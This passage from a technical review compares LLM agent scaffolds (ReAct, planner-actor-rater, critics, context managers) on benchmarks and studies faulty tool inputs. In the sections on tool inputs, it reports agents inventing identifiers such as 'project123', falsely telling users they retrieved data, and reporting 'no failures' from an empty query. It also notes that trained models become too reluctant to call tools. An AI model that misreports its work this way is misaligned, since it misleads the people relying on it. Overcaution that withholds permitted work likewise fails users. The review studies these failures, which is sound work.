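A long list of tools seems to make an unfamiliar format harder to follow, but the evidence comes mainly from MCPVerse. Patel and colleagues also increased the number of tool definitions to 128 in a small test. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points with JSON calls and rose by 5.5 with code, even though the code condition's definitions were in the prompt. Most of that rise came from models that had done badly with the short list. The tasks were simpler than those in MCPVerse and several of the models were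 newer, and either difference could explain why adding tools did so little harm.

Weaker models make more malformed calls, but a scaffold can reduce the number. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models had error rates of 18.6% and 20.4% when trying to open web pages. The rates rose to 22.6% and 24.6% when the scaffold hid earlier error messages along with old observations. Keeping an error in the scratchpad can therefore help the model correct later calls, though the model may also repeat the faulty output.

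But a strong model can still do worse when the format changes. In MCPVerse, Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-highest native score with few tools and lost the most from the change, while Qwen3-30B had the lowest score and lost nothing. A stronger model is better at following a format's rules, but it still has the habits it acquired in training.

A gap in scores between written and native calls can also reflect a difference in reasoning. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) tested GPT-4o with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. Without the request, GPT-4o scored 78.5% with written calls and 74.8% with native calls. Adding the request closed the gap by raising the native score to 78.8%, while the written score barely changed, at 78.7%.

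## Comparisons of the loop with other scaffolds

Actions written as text and native tool calls are two ways to run the same loop. In both, one model picks each step, reads the result and decides when the task is finished. Other scaffolds divide this work among model calls with different prompts, and sometimes among different models.

Researchers comparing ReAct with other scaffolds found differences in success rates ranging from almost zero to about 48 percentage points, and some of the more elaborate scaffolds did worse than ReAct. The results depend heavily on the model, and several of the experiments changed other things besides the loop.

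### What the alternatives change

A ReAct agent chooses one step at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "myopic" and adds that such agents can get stuck in loops and must reread the whole history at every call.

A *plan-then-execute* scaffold begins with a call in which the model has no tools and can only write a plan. For order 417, it might be:

```
1. Look up order 417 and note the number of tiles.
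2. Divide that number by 12.
3. Round up and give the answer in boxes.
```

The scaffold then passes the plan to an executor, which may be the same model or a cheaper one, to carry out with the tools. The plan should keep the agent from getting off track or forgetting a requirement. It fails if the lookup returns two kinds of tile that need different boxes, unless the scaffold has a rule for planning again. A common hybrid makes a plan first and runs a ReAct loop inside each step. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) connects the plan and the loop more closely by having the agent compare its situation with the current subgoal at every turn. Planning is also common in coding tools. According to *DCAS* (2026), Claude Code and OpenCode plan before changing any code, while mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines, has no planning phase.

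A *planner-actor-rater* scaffold adds a check on the answer. The planner writes a short list of steps, the actor uses the tools and submits an answer, and the rater either accepts it or sends it back with a reason so the planner can revise the list. A plain ReAct loop ends as soon as the model gives a final answer. If the lookup returned 260 but the model divided 240 by 12, the clerk gets "20 boxes". A rater could catch this error by comparing the division with the lookup, although a rater that runs on the same model may also miss it.

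A *critic* checks the model's output before it reaches the tool, so it can block malformed calculator input such as `[order quantity] / 12`. A *context manager* replaces the growing scratchpad with a short record of tool results. It leaves out the agent's reasoning, so the model can't mistake a wrong thought from the third step for a fact in the tenth.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared ReAct with a planner-actor-rater scaffold and a plan-then-execute scaffold. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts planned at each question for every combination of scaffold and model. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

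The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, excluding runs that a software defect ruined. The last two columns give the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst scaffolds.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Plan-then-execute | Gap, Level 2 | Gap, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22 | 13 |
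| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 4 |

Before collecting the data, Starace registered a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1 but failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap of all. Starace offers a ceiling effect as one possible explanation, since Opus already answered 83% of the Level 1 questions correctly with ReAct, which left a better scaffold little room to improve its score.

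The gap between the highest and lowest scaffold scores is similar for Haiku and Opus, but Opus did worst with ReAct and Haiku did worst with plan-then-execute. This gap slightly overstates the scaffold's effect, because chance alone would make the highest and lowest scores differ. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differ by more than chance could explain.

Another registered prediction was that plan-then-execute would help with questions that come with a document. It didn't, but there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all the Level 2 ones correctly with ReAct.

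The 28-point gap for Opus depends on how one counts the ruined runs. The defect affected Claude models when the evaluation software had trimmed old tool calls from the context and the agent then tried to open a web address from one of those calls. Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the company's Python library couldn't read, and the run ended. This happened 314 times, always in the two structured scaffolds. If these runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points. Leaving them out probably overstates the gap, since trimming happens in long runs, which tend to involve hard questions. If the 43 runs that Opus lost with the planner-actor-rater scaffold had succeeded as often as its ReAct runs did, the gap would be 23 points.

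### Different tools, and no reasoning mode

The bigger problem is that the ReAct agent had different tools. Starace used the evaluation software's standard ReAct agent, which had a web browser that keeps its state between calls but no text editor. The other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The comparisons with ReAct therefore measure the combined effect of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges.

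At Level 2, ReAct agents averaged 22.0 tool calls per run, against 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for plan-then-execute. Some of the extra calls probably came from using a browser, since finding a fact by opening pages one at a time takes more calls than a search. Fewer calls didn't always save money. Opus cost $0.57 per correct answer with ReAct and $0.86 with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini's cost fell from $0.49 with ReAct to $0.23 with plan-then-execute.

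Starace also measured how often runs in which a tool returned an error still ended in a correct answer. The average rates at Level 2 were 38% for ReAct, 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for plan-then-execute. However, the 57% includes a perfect score for Haiku from a single run. For the three models with more than a handful of errors in every scaffold (GPT-5.5, Opus and Sonnet), the averages are 40%, 43% and 57% respectively, so planner-actor-rater's lead over ReAct shrinks from 19 points to 3. The measure also depends on overall accuracy, because a scaffold that gets more questions right will tend to get more right after an error, even if it handles errors no better.

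The two structured scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of control structure. Haiku scored 26 points higher at Level 2 with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with plan-then-execute. The other three models showed no clear difference. These results are stronger evidence that control structure matters than the 28-point difference is, and they also show that the best structure can differ between models.

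Reasoning mode was off for every model. Starace had planned to leave it on but found that its cost varied unpredictably between providers. Turning it off may have made the planning calls more valuable, though it doesn't favour one scaffold by design. A model that reasons before its first action can plan at that point, so a separate planner might add little, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Adding a critic and a context manager

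*DeReAct* keeps more of the setup constant, since the agent has the same prompt with and without the additions. In simplified form, its loop is:

```
repeat up to 1,000 times:
    thought, action = agent(state, first and latest steps)
    if the critic rejects the action or is less than 70% confident:
        return the critic's reason to the agent; run nothing
    else:
        result = run(action)
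        state, done = context_manager(state, thought, action, result)
        if done: stop
```

The agent can propose a final answer, but only the context manager can end the run as a success. The researchers tested the full design, the critic alone and the context manager alone on 165 GAIA questions and 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The table shows ReAct's success rate in per cent and the change in percentage points with each of these three versions.

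| Benchmark and agent | ReAct | Critic only | Context manager only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 | +0.7 | +4.9 | +6.5 |
| GAIA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 | +1.2 | +4.4 | +4.2 |
| GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6 | −2.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.0 | +6.6 | −3.5 | +7.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9 | +2.4 | +3.3 | +5.2 |
| SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.9 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

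The weakest agent gained the most and the strongest had no measurable gain, which is the opposite of Starace's result for Claude at Level 2. The two results are compatible because a critic can only help with errors the agent makes. When used alone on SWE-bench, the critic blocked 33% of Qwen's actions but only about 2% of Sonnet's and Opus's.

Frequent intervention by the context manager doesn't guarantee better results. It rejected about 93% of Qwen's final answers on both benchmarks, but by itself it improved results on GAIA and worsened them on SWE-bench. A judge model that read a sample of those SWE-bench runs rated the context manager's record as good in only 28% of them. A weak context manager can also hold back a strong agent. Opus lost 5.0 points on GAIA with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 as its context manager and the longer of two history windows. The table shows Opus with Opus as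 its context manager, which was the best of several configurations tested, so even "no measurable gain" is a slightly favourable result for the context manager.

The published SWE-bench prompt instructs the critic to prefer approval when its confidence is below 0.7, but the program blocks every action with a confidence below that threshold. A low-confidence approval therefore has the same effect as a rejection.

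The additions did change how Opus reached its answers. In a judge model's ratings, the share of GAIA runs in which the collected evidence supported the answer rose from 61.3% to 69.7%, and the share in which the agent stated that it was guessing fell from 21.0% to 15.1%. Someone who has to rely on the answers may find the additions worthwhile even if the score stays the same.

A critic that checks each action before execution can make actions more valid without making the agent more successful. *Prefix Executability* (2026) used ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark, to test a GPT-5.4 ReAct agent that was given a plan. Adding the critic raised one of the paper's executability scores from 0.48 to 0.94, but the agent without it had the highest final success rate, at 69%.

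### Better control or more computation?

Every added role uses more computation, and a plain loop might also improve if it had the same budget. On GAIA, the average cost of a run with Qwen rose from $0.02 with ReAct to $3.67 with DeReAct, mainly because of a few very long runs. Three ReAct attempts produced at least one correct answer for 48% of the questions, compared with 41.4% correct for a single DeReAct attempt. (Someone would still have to recognise the correct answer among the three.)

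*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines how much of a search-based agent's advantage over ReAct comes from extra attempts. It compares the search agent with a single ReAct run and with three ReAct runs from which a judge picks one. With DeepSeek-V4 on SWE-bench, the success rates were 38.4% for one run, 41.0% for three runs and a judge, and 40.0% for search. In the household game ALFWorld, they were 44.0%, 52.6% and 91.8%. Extra attempts thus explain the whole gain from search on SWE-bench but only a small part of it in ALFWorld.

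A scaffold can also change how a run is controlled without adding another model. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction so that an agent would stop and report when it had trouble. A small program then resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal. This raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. Rodionov then had the program reset the game after each loss instead of leaving this to the agent, which already had a description of when to reset. This closed roughly 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to an agent built for ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov still can't say how much of the improvement came from better control and how much from additional computation.

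### Fitting the loop to a weak model

Some models need a simpler loop before they can be meaningfully compared. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design machine-learning experiments. The tested model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the tested model reads the report and decides what to try next. Most models did this in a minimal ReAct scaffold with a shell, web search, and tools for reading web pages and waiting until an experiment ends.

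GPT-4, GPT-4o and other older models weren't reliable at long tasks with tools, so Jaffe and Sherburn built a reduced version called ReAct-Shim. At every turn, the prompt contains the task and the history of experiments, and the model only has to write the next experiment description. The scaffold returns the outcome or a reason for rejecting the description, and the run ends after 15 rejections in a row. This is still a loop of actions and observations, but with only one kind of action, so the model can't choose the wrong tool or misspell its name.

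If GPT-4 had been run in the ordinary loop, a low score could have meant that it designs poor experiments or that it handles tools badly. In preliminary tests, o1 and o3 did equally well in the ordinary loop and the simpler scaffold, which makes it more reasonable to put old and new models on the same chart. But because o1 and o3 can manage the ordinary loop, these tests don't show how much the simpler scaffold helps GPT-4. It might even hurt GPT-4's performance, since GPT-4 can no longer search the web or inspect the data.

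Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether dividing the work between two agents had held models back. Their main measure is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a score, divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it only designed the experiments and 0.80 when it also wrote and ran the code, which is no real difference. In another variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to write 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment. The model was 1.38 times as efficient as in the normal loop, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18 and the total cost was 53% higher.

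### Why a 28-point gap can go with a 1.5% share

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variance in success. Their result differs from Starace's mainly because they compared two encodings of the same loop, while Starace compared three control structures, one of them with different tools.

The two numbers also measure different things. A gap compares the best and worst scaffold for one model. A variance share asks how much of the spread in all the results goes with the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which uses "harness" for the scaffold, divides the spread into the effect of the model, the effect of the scaffold, their interaction and the variation between repeated runs. The interaction is large when a scaffold suits some models better than others. The paper then defines the scaffold's share as

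$$\frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T}$$

where $SS_H$ is the sum of squares for the scaffold, $SS_{MH}$ is the one for the interaction, and $SS_T$ is the total.

In Starace's fifteen Level 2 averages, the model accounts for 74.5% of the spread, the scaffold for 12.8% and the interaction between them for 12.7%. The scaffold's share is therefore 12.8%, or 25.5% if it includes the interaction. Ríos-García and colleagues modelled each scaffold as having the same effect on every model, so their 1.5% for the scaffold excludes the interaction.

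The share becomes far smaller if the total includes the variation between individual runs. A run is either right or wrong, and with an average success rate of 66% the variance is 0.66 × 0.34. The average scores of the three scaffolds lie 9.2, 6.2 and 3.0 points from the overall average. If every combination has equal weight, the scaffold's share is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\left(0.092^2 + 0.062^2 + 0.030^2\right)}{0.66 \times 0.34} \approx 0.02$$

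or about 2%. The data with the 28-point gap thus also give a 2% share, because most of the variation comes from which question the agent has to answer, which model it uses and luck. (Ríos-García and colleagues divide by explained variance instead, so the 2% and the 1.5% are only loosely comparable.)

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also reports that, in programming, the scaffold had a small effect overall but a larger one on a particular model. Three models each attempted 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The task explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%, yet the model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. The scaffold's small share of the variance doesn't show that the choice of scaffold is unimportant, just as the model's small share doesn't show that the choice of model is. Kimi K3 also needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in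 one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

### What a ReAct score measures

A ReAct agent's benchmark score depends on the loop and tools as well as the model. In Starace's Level 2 results, GPT-5.5 leads with ReAct, Gemini leads with plan-then-execute, and Opus leads with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, excluding the ruined runs. Some of these leads are small enough to be chance, but ranking the models on ReAct alone would have put Opus 21 points behind GPT-5.5.

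For most of these models, a ReAct score works as a lower bound on what the model can do. The model can still score lower in another scaffold, as Haiku did with plan-then-execute.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends comparing models on a fixed or closely matched scaffold. If each developer tunes a scaffold for its own model, the comparison is between complete systems, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't isolate the model. However, a fixed scaffold can happen to suit one model, so TasteVal used two and checked where they overlapped.

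A test of whether a new scaffold beats ReAct should give the ReAct baseline the same tools and a comparable budget, and it should include enough tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on simulated customer service tasks, and ReAct came last for all three. GPT-4o scored 66.7% with native tool calls and 40.0% with ReAct. However, there were only 15 tasks, so the gap was four tasks, and an identical rerun of another model-scaffold combination changed its score by two tasks.

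Existing leaderboards can't easily supply the missing comparisons. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that most scaffolds on them appear in only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the difficulty of the tasks. Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold on the same benchmark, which would show whether a score depends on the loop.

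## Tests with missing or wrong tool inputs

A planner can put an agent's steps in a sensible order and a critic can block some bad ones, but a tool still runs on whatever input the model writes. If the clerk's question contains no order number, or the lookup hasn't run yet, the model may make up the missing value.

Most agents recover better when a faulty input produces an error message than when the tool accepts a wrong value. Restricting an input to a list of valid values works very well where such a list exists. Training can also teach models to ask the user for a missing value, but it makes some of them too reluctant to call tools.

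### Four kinds of faulty input

Suppose the tile shop's tools take their inputs as JSON, and the clerk has asked about "this morning's order", which is order 417. These four calls are all faulty:

```
order_lookup  {}
calculator    {"expression": "[order quantity] / 12"}
order_lookup  {"order_number": 418}
order_lookup  {"order_id": 417}
```

A parser accepts all four inputs, even though the first is empty, the second contains a placeholder, the third has an invented order number, and the fourth has the right number under the wrong parameter name.

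A schema check compares the input with the tool's definition. In *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for improving tool calls, this check looks for missing and undeclared fields, wrong types, numbers outside their limits, and text that doesn't match an allowed list or pattern. The tool itself is the last chance to notice a problem:

| Faulty input | Schema check | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Rejects it if the field is required | Usually returns an error, but may return every order if the number is an optional filter |
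| Placeholder | Rejects it in a number field, accepts it in a text field like the calculator's | A calculator returns an error, but a search engine searches for the phrase |
| Invented order number | Accepts it unless the schema lists the valid orders | Returns another order, an error or an empty result |
| Wrong parameter name | Rejects it as an undeclared field | Usually returns an error, but some tools ignore unknown fields |

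*StateMirror* (2026) adds a check for coding agents that inspects the real environment before a command runs, for example to see whether a file or test exists. In one case, an agent passed 100 to a search tool where a file name belonged, and the check found no such file. A similar check in the tile shop would catch order 418 if there were no such order, but not if the order belonged to another customer.

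A value can be legitimate even if it isn't in the conversation. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, accepts values that follow from simple arithmetic or a standard code, such as "ORD" for Chicago O'Hare. It treats an invented value as less serious if the tool only reads data, the call fails harmlessly and no wrong information reaches the user.

### When an invented value returns nothing

A tool that only reads data can still cause harm if the agent misreads an empty result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent for factory data that was asked about quality problems at the bonding station. The agent searched for `BOND-1`, but the station's identifier was `S4`. The database returned no rows, so the agent reported that the station had no recorded failures, when it had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

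Nothing in this run looks like an error. The query was valid, and the agent would also get an empty result for a station with no defects.

Developers could at least write instructions for such cases, but they often don't. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) audited the prompts in nine production frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do after an error or an unusable result.

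Chethan then tested Qwen3-32B on 72 questions about six simulated businesses, using 12 tools for each. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 31 identifiers (43%) and got only 14 questions right. When the tools accepted only listed identifiers, with an explanation of each one, it invented none and got all 72 right.

The 43% may be too low. Chethan's results table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 inventions, but the text counts those 27 among the 31. According to the text, only 14 identifiers matched the database, which would leave 58, or 81%, that didn't. The improvement is large under any of these readings.

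A list of allowed values almost guarantees that the agent won't invent an identifier, so the 72 correct results are more informative, because the agent could still have chosen a valid identifier for the wrong station. But the list included descriptions, so the experiment measured the combined effect of restriction and extra information. Chethan acknowledges this and expects a plain list to prevent most inventions. A bare list from S1 to S6 would rule out `BOND-1`, but the model couldn't tell from it which station does the bonding.

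Someone also has to write the list, which Chethan estimates takes four to eight hours per business once the information is available, plus one to three days of research. This is reasonable for six stations, but a shop's order numbers change all day, so it may be easier to check those when the call arrives. Chethan's system also checks values this way. It rejects `BOND-1` with an error that lists the valid stations, and the agent then tries `S4`.

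### Recovery from injected errors

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, tested how well agents with a ReAct prompt recover from a faulty call. They took successful runs with real web tools, cut them off partway and added one faulty call with its result. The call used an irrelevant tool, left out all the parameters, changed a parameter's name or randomly altered a value. The agent then had to finish the task. The table shows how many percentage points the completion rate fell:

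| Model | Wrong tool | No parameters | Wrong name | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 7.5 | 13.0 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
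| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

Wrong values did the most harm to five of the six open-weight models, and larger versions of these models did only slightly better. The 72B Qwen model almost always recovered from a tool call without parameters, but it lost 13 points after a wrong value, about as much as the 7B version.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that correcting a format error takes instruction-following, which improves with model size, whereas noticing a wrong value takes reasoning. The difference could also arise because a missing parameter usually produces an error message, while a wrong value often produces a normal-looking result. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

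The paper's summary reports a drop of more than 12 points in most cases of parameter errors, but the table shows this in only 8 of 27 cases. GPT-4o lost less from a wrong value than from a wrong name, though the 2.4 points amount to about five tasks in 200 test runs. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the results don't show how often agents make them.

Looking up the correct value after an error seems to help. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, ran nine models with a ReAct prompt on copies of business services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Such lookups predicted higher scores for eight of the models, and repeating the same call predicted lower scores for eight. These are correlations, and hard tasks could cause both the repeated calls and the low scores.

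Including the relevant service's documentation in the prompt reduced the share of runs with hallucinations by 21.2 percentage points and raised recovery from parameter errors by 21.3 points. It also added thousands of tokens to each prompt. Including the documentation for all four services took about 22,300 tokens and didn't reliably improve the overall score.

### Why agents write these inputs

No one seems to have published a count of literal placeholders, such as `[order quantity]`, in tool arguments. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) comes close. It includes a prompt for checking training data that treats "hallucinated or placeholders" arguments as one fault, but it doesn't count either kind. The proposed explanations for placeholders therefore rest mostly on evidence about other errors.

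The call format may lead models to fill in placeholders. A ReAct prompt has a line for the action input, and the model has to write something there even if it doesn't know the value yet. A forced native call creates the same problem. The prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) includes an instruction never to invent missing arguments, but the interface forces a tool call, so the model can't comply with both when a required value is missing. This explanation is conjecture, because none of these studies compares forced and optional calls on the same requests.

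Models can invent missing inputs even when they aren't forced to call a tool. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) removed a required value from 1,062 requests and let models choose between calling the tool, asking for the value, answering directly and saying they couldn't answer. Llama models usually called the tool anyway. Qwen models asked for the value more than half the time but still often chose to call the tool with an invented one.

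A model may also write several steps at once. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 runs in which proprietary models gave a wrong answer and no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same output. The scaffold had no stop sequence, and its parser gave the answer priority over the action. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* warns that Claude may occasionally send calls together when one depends on another. If an agent writes the division before the lookup has returned 260, it has to put something in the number's place. Models do write ahead, but neither source reports what they put in the dependent inputs, so the link to placeholders is an inference.

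Models might also copy any placeholders in the format description, the way Dobrovsky and colleagues saw models copy job IDs from example runs. No test has established that they copy placeholders.

*Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked a Llama 3.1 agent for a translated document without naming the project or the job. The agent filled in `project123` and `job123`, which look like sample values from documentation but could equally be inventions. A filter for square brackets would have missed these values. Neither call returned an error, and the agent told the user that it had retrieved both.

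The same example suggests that these failures don't come only from prompts that offer no way to ask the user. Xu and colleagues' prompt used the "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input" format and included a function for asking the user, with an instruction to use it when a value was missing, but the agent didn't use it. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo hallucinated in 63.4% of its tool calls and GPT-4o in 8.3%, so having the option isn't enough for every model. The study didn't test a prompt without the option, so we can't tell how much it helped.

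### Training models to ask

In work that first appeared in 2024, Xu and colleagues trained small models to ask the user or change tools when values were missing or the tools were unsuitable. They prepared 10,000 tasks, hid necessary values in 3,000 and replaced the tools with unsuitable ones in another 3,000. The models first learned from examples when to do each. The researchers then trained them to prefer a correct call over asking or changing tools, and either of these over a hallucinated call.

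The share of hallucinated calls fell from 50.8% to 14.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 49.2% to 17.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. These averages include calls to irrelevant tools, needlessly repeated calls and calls with invented values. Llama's success rate, excluding answers that relied on hallucinated calls, rose from 65.3% to 77.2%.

GPT-4o labelled the calls in both the preference training and the final test, so the models may have learned some of GPT-4o's own quirks. Human reviewers agreed with 45 of 50 of its labels for invented values. Asking the user ended the run, so the test shows that the models learned to stop and ask, but not that they could finish the task after getting an answer.

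In the translated document case, the trained agent first called a tool that lists all projects and needs no input. It asked the user only after that tool reported a missing access token. This order seems right, since a question takes up the user's time and an agent shouldn't need to ask for information it can look up.

Training a model to ask questions or decline can also make it too cautious. Ross and colleagues partly blame models' failure to ask for missing inputs on public training data, which contain many tool calls but few follow-up questions. They added examples of asking and declining when training a 4-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on their benchmark rose from 47.8% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Preference training, which also showed the model wrong responses, reduced the loss to 3.9 points. An 8-billion-parameter model with the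 same preference training had no loss.

Most of these scores come from comparing the probabilities of four prewritten replies, so a model might only have learned the wording of the right ones. But the 8-billion-parameter model's score also rose, from 34.8 to 66.1, on a related measure for which it wrote its own replies.

### Checking values against the context

A scaffold could require every input value to appear in the user's request or an earlier observation. This rule would catch order 418 but would also reject a correct default value or a date in a different format. Developers can instead use a second model as a judge, which is more flexible but makes similar mistakes.

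Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, tested seven such judges. They set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct values, then compared correct values that were visible in the conversation with correct values that came from elsewhere. For a source $p$, the gap is

$$\text{Gap}(p) = A(\text{visible}) - A(p)$$

where $A$ is the share of correct values that the judge accepts. On one benchmark, the gap was 56 to 81 points for values from earlier steps that the judge's input no longer showed. In one example, an agent correctly copied a vehicle ID from a long search result. The judges' input contained only the first 1,000 characters of that result, and all four judges in the example rejected the ID.

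On another benchmark, the gap for correct default values was 14 to 51 points, even though the judge could read the default in the tool's description. So missing information can't be the only cause.

Four of the judges were also tested with the correct value hidden and a wrong value visible. They scored the correct value higher in only 27% to 40% of comparisons. In the tile shop, if the scaffold had trimmed "260 tiles" from the judge's input but left "240 tiles" from another order, the judge would probably accept 240 and reject the correct number, 260.

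Ma and colleagues had a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value and its source, without seeing the agent's proposed value. With this note, the judges ranked correct values above wrong ones in more than 98% of comparisons on the same test. The method requires an extra model call over the whole history.

Hiding the proposed value from this model seems important. When the researchers instead showed the judges excerpts from the history that contained the proposed value, three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of the 59 wrong values. An excerpt can mention order 418 even if the clerk meant a different order.

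### Rejecting unknown tools and arguments

Checking that a tool exists and that the arguments match its schema takes much less work. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, sent ten models 60 requests designed to provoke faulty calls, once with calls written as JSON text and once with native calls. The models produced 322 faulty calls, and the check rejected all of them. This result was guaranteed because the check applies the same rules that define a faulty call.

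Models invented 34 tools with written calls and 3 with native calls. Claude Opus 4.8 made no faulty native calls, though it made no call for 70% of those requests. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with native calls, making a faulty call for 62% of requests, compared with 55% for written calls.

The 322 included 147 values of the wrong type, such as "all of it" where the tool required an amount. That phrase is much like a placeholder, but the 147 also include other type errors, so the figure isn't a count of placeholders.

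Iyer reports that the check rejected no valid calls, but it did reject 21 numbers that were wrong only in format, such as "100" in quotation marks, which a more lenient program could have converted. The strict version also rejected every correct call to a tool whose name appeared on two servers, unless the model specified the server. Letting the program choose between equally trusted servers solved this, but the program could choose the wrong one.

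Arguments meant for one tool can pass another tool's schema check. In a scripted test, Iyer swapped in arguments from other tools, and 61 of 400 such calls passed because the fields happened to match.

Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends using strict schemas to prevent undeclared parameters. If Claude chooses values outside an allowed list, it recommends shortening the list or providing example inputs.

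## What recorded runs show about repetition, contradiction and stopping

An agent can write valid calls throughout a run and still fail because it repeats one of them, ignores what it has found or stops at the wrong time. Researchers need the record of the whole run to study these problems.

Failed runs tend to contain more repeated actions and ignored results than successful ones, but not more thoughts that contradict each other. Agents also keep using a tool that returns nothing useful, even when they identify the problem. A rule that the scaffold enforces changes this behaviour much more reliably than an instruction in the prompt.

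### How researchers label a run

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, split 120 finished runs into thoughts, actions and results, and labelled how each piece related to the next. They developed the labels as they read, a method called open coding, and labelled about 14,000 pairs.

In the tile shop, an agent might write that it should look up order 417 but then call the calculator, so the action doesn't match the thought. If the lookup returns 260 tiles but the agent divides 240 by 12, the result did not affect the next action.

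Labels like these show how often a pattern occurs and whether it is more common in failed runs, but not whether it caused the failures, as Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge. A hard bug can make an agent both repeat itself and fail, and a longer run gives the agent more chances to make every kind of mistake. The labels also cover only neighbouring steps, so they would miss the repetition when an agent alternates between the same two actions.

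### Three software agents

The runs came from three agents that fix bugs, with 40 runs each, of which about 10 were successful. RepairAgent took 34 steps on average, OpenHands 29 and AutoCodeRover 6. The table shows how often each problem occurred, in per cent of the relevant pairs:

| Agent and outcome | Thought repeats the last one | Thought contradicts the last one | Action doesn't match thought | Action repeats the last one | Result doesn't influence next action |
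|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent, success | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| RepairAgent, failure | 9.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| OpenHands, success | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| OpenHands, failure | 1.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| AutoCodeRover, success | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| AutoCodeRover, failure | 1.2 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 27.2 |

All three agents repeated actions more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The evidence is weak for AutoCodeRover, because the percentages suggest that its successful runs contained only about 41 pairs of consecutive actions, which would include just three repeats at the rate for failed runs.

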